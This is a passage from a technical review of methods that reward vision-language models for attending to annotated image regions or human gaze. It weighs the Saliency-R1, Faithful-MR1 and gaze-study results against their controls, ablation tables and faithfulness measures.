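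Another version rewarded the model only for its overlap score, not for correct answers. Its average accuracy on the nine benchmarks was just 0.6 points below that of the full method. Attending to the right region may be nearly enough to produce the right answer. Alternatively, this stage of training may improve accuracy regardless of what it rewards, perhaps by making the model's responses shorter and more orderly. The paper does not test a reward for overlap with the wrong box, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

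Berger and colleagues ran the closest available control in their tests of Self-Saliency. Rewarding attention to annotators' boxes did barely better than rewarding attention to a fixed central rectangle or using no attention reward. Their study used a different model and more benchmarks, so it does not refute the 1.5-point gain, but it makes that gain look less general.

*Saliency-R1* tests whether the trained model relies on the annotated region by adding visual noise to either that region or the background, then measuring accuracy.

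| Model | No noise | Light noise on the evidence | Heavy noise on the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.8% | 60.8% | 55.4% |
| After training | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.0% |

Light noise on the annotated evidence region lowered the original model's accuracy by 10.0 points and the trained model's by 16.4, so the trained model depended more on that region. This is better evidence than any overlap score because it comes from an intervention on the image. Heavy background noise lowered both models' accuracy by 15.4 points from their respective starting levels, although the paper says that background noise harmed the trained model less.

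The comparison doesn't show what caused the greater reliance on the evidence, because the trained model had also learned from 272,881 examples of written reasoning and from rewards for correct answers. To attribute it to the overlap reward, the team would have had to run the same test on the version trained without that reward. The test also doesn't show whether the patches that the attention map ranks highest after training are still the ones whose removal matters most.

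### Rewarding attention where the image matters

*Faithful-MR1* (2026) uses both kinds of signal. In its first stage, the model reads an instruction to gather the relevant visual evidence into a special token before it starts to reason. If s is the share of that token's attention that falls inside the annotated boxes, the loss is

loss = −0.8 log s − 0.2 log(1 − s)

The loss is 1.33 when s is 0.2, falls to its minimum of 0.50 when s is 0.8, and rises to 0.93 when s is 0.99. Minimizing the loss therefore does not train the model to ignore the rest of the image completely.

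The second stage uses an intervention to calculate part of the reward. The team masks the annotated regions to find which words in the model's response depend on the evidence, meaning those whose probability changes. The model receives an extra reward if its answer is correct and these words give the image, on average, more than twice as much attention as its other words do.

This reward counts attention to the whole image, so a model can earn it without attending to the right region. A model can also earn it without attending more to any part of the image. Suppose the words that depend on the evidence give the image 0.30 of their attention and the other words give it 0.20. The ratio is 1.5, which is too low to earn the reward. If the other words drop to 0.14, the ratio rises to 2.1 and the model earns it.

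The next table shows how the average score of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on seven benchmarks, most of them mathematical, changed as the team added each part.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers | 47.9 |
| Plus ordinary training on the first-stage examples | 48.6 |
| Plus the special token and its attention loss | 49.2 |
| Plus the attention reward | 51.3 |

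Pulling attention towards the boxes added 0.6 points, and the reward added 2.1. There was no control with random boxes in the first stage or randomly masked regions in the second, so it is unknown how much the boxes' positions contributed. The boxes came from another model, Gemini-3-Flash, which had the correct answer when it drew them. In a smaller model, a moderate weight on either term improved consistency across different versions of the same problem, but the highest weight tested made it worse than with no attention term.

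To measure faithfulness, the team used Gemini-3-Flash to judge whether a model's reasoning properly used each fact that the model had correctly read from a diagram. The share of facts used properly was 63.3% in the original model and 66.7% after the full training. This tests the written reasoning. The paper does not report masking the patches that the special token attends to, which would show whether the token's attention map marks what the answer depends on.

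### Human gaze with a shuffled control

Sarch, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze*, ran the control that the other recent studies lack. They recorded 7,109 trials in which people answered hard questions about charts, counted objects or searched for something in a detailed picture. They gave a large model each image and question, along with a list of the points where the person's gaze had rested, and it wrote reasoning in which every step cites a point in the image. They discarded reasoning that was wrong or contradictory and trained Qwen3-VL-8B on the rest.

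The versions differ in how closely the large model had to follow the gaze. In the shuffled version, it had to write a step for every gaze point, but the points came from a different trial. The table gives accuracy in percent and agreement in bits. One bit means the trained model's cited points make the places where people looked about twice as probable as an even spread would. Half of the human data predicts the other half with an agreement of 1.97 bits.

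| Gaze behind the training examples | Accuracy | Agreement | Accuracy after reinforcement | Agreement after reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 0.71 | 68.8 | 0.99 |
| Every point, shuffled | 55.8 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Every point | 55.9 | 1.04 | 65.3 | 1.03 |
| Some of the points | 62.8 | 0.82 | 67.3 | 0.99 |
| Points as a guide, others allowed | 65.3 | 0.84 | 68.8 | 1.15 |

When the large model had to use every gaze point, training on correct gaze and on shuffled gaze led to the same accuracy, which was much lower than with no gaze. This was despite the model trained on correct gaze agreeing well with people and the one trained on shuffled gaze not agreeing at all. Wrong regions hurt accuracy here but helped in the study by Shrestha and colleagues, and in both studies the right regions did no better than the wrong ones. People recheck things and glance at things that turn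 out not to matter, and a model that has to explain every such glance probably learns to write cluttered reasoning.

Using gaze as a loose guide gave the best accuracy at first, 1.1 points above no gaze, but the team did not run a shuffled-gaze control for this version. The small gain disappeared after reinforcement learning for correct answers, when both versions reached 68.8%. The version guided by gaze still agreed more with people about where to point, and its statements about the image more often matched the points it cited for them. Sarch and colleagues present this as an advantage in its own right, which is fair if users will check those points. However, the points are regions the model cites, and the study measures neither the model's internal attention nor whether its answer depended on those regions.

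The reinforcement stage used no gaze data, yet agreement rose from 0.71 to 0.99 bits in the model that had never been trained on gaze. In *Saliency-R1*, the version trained without an overlap reward also put more of its attention map inside the annotated boxes than the original model did. Training a model to answer correctly can therefore make its attention more like people's. When a study finds that its more accurate models also agree better with human attention, greater accuracy may have led to the agreement, rather than the other way around.
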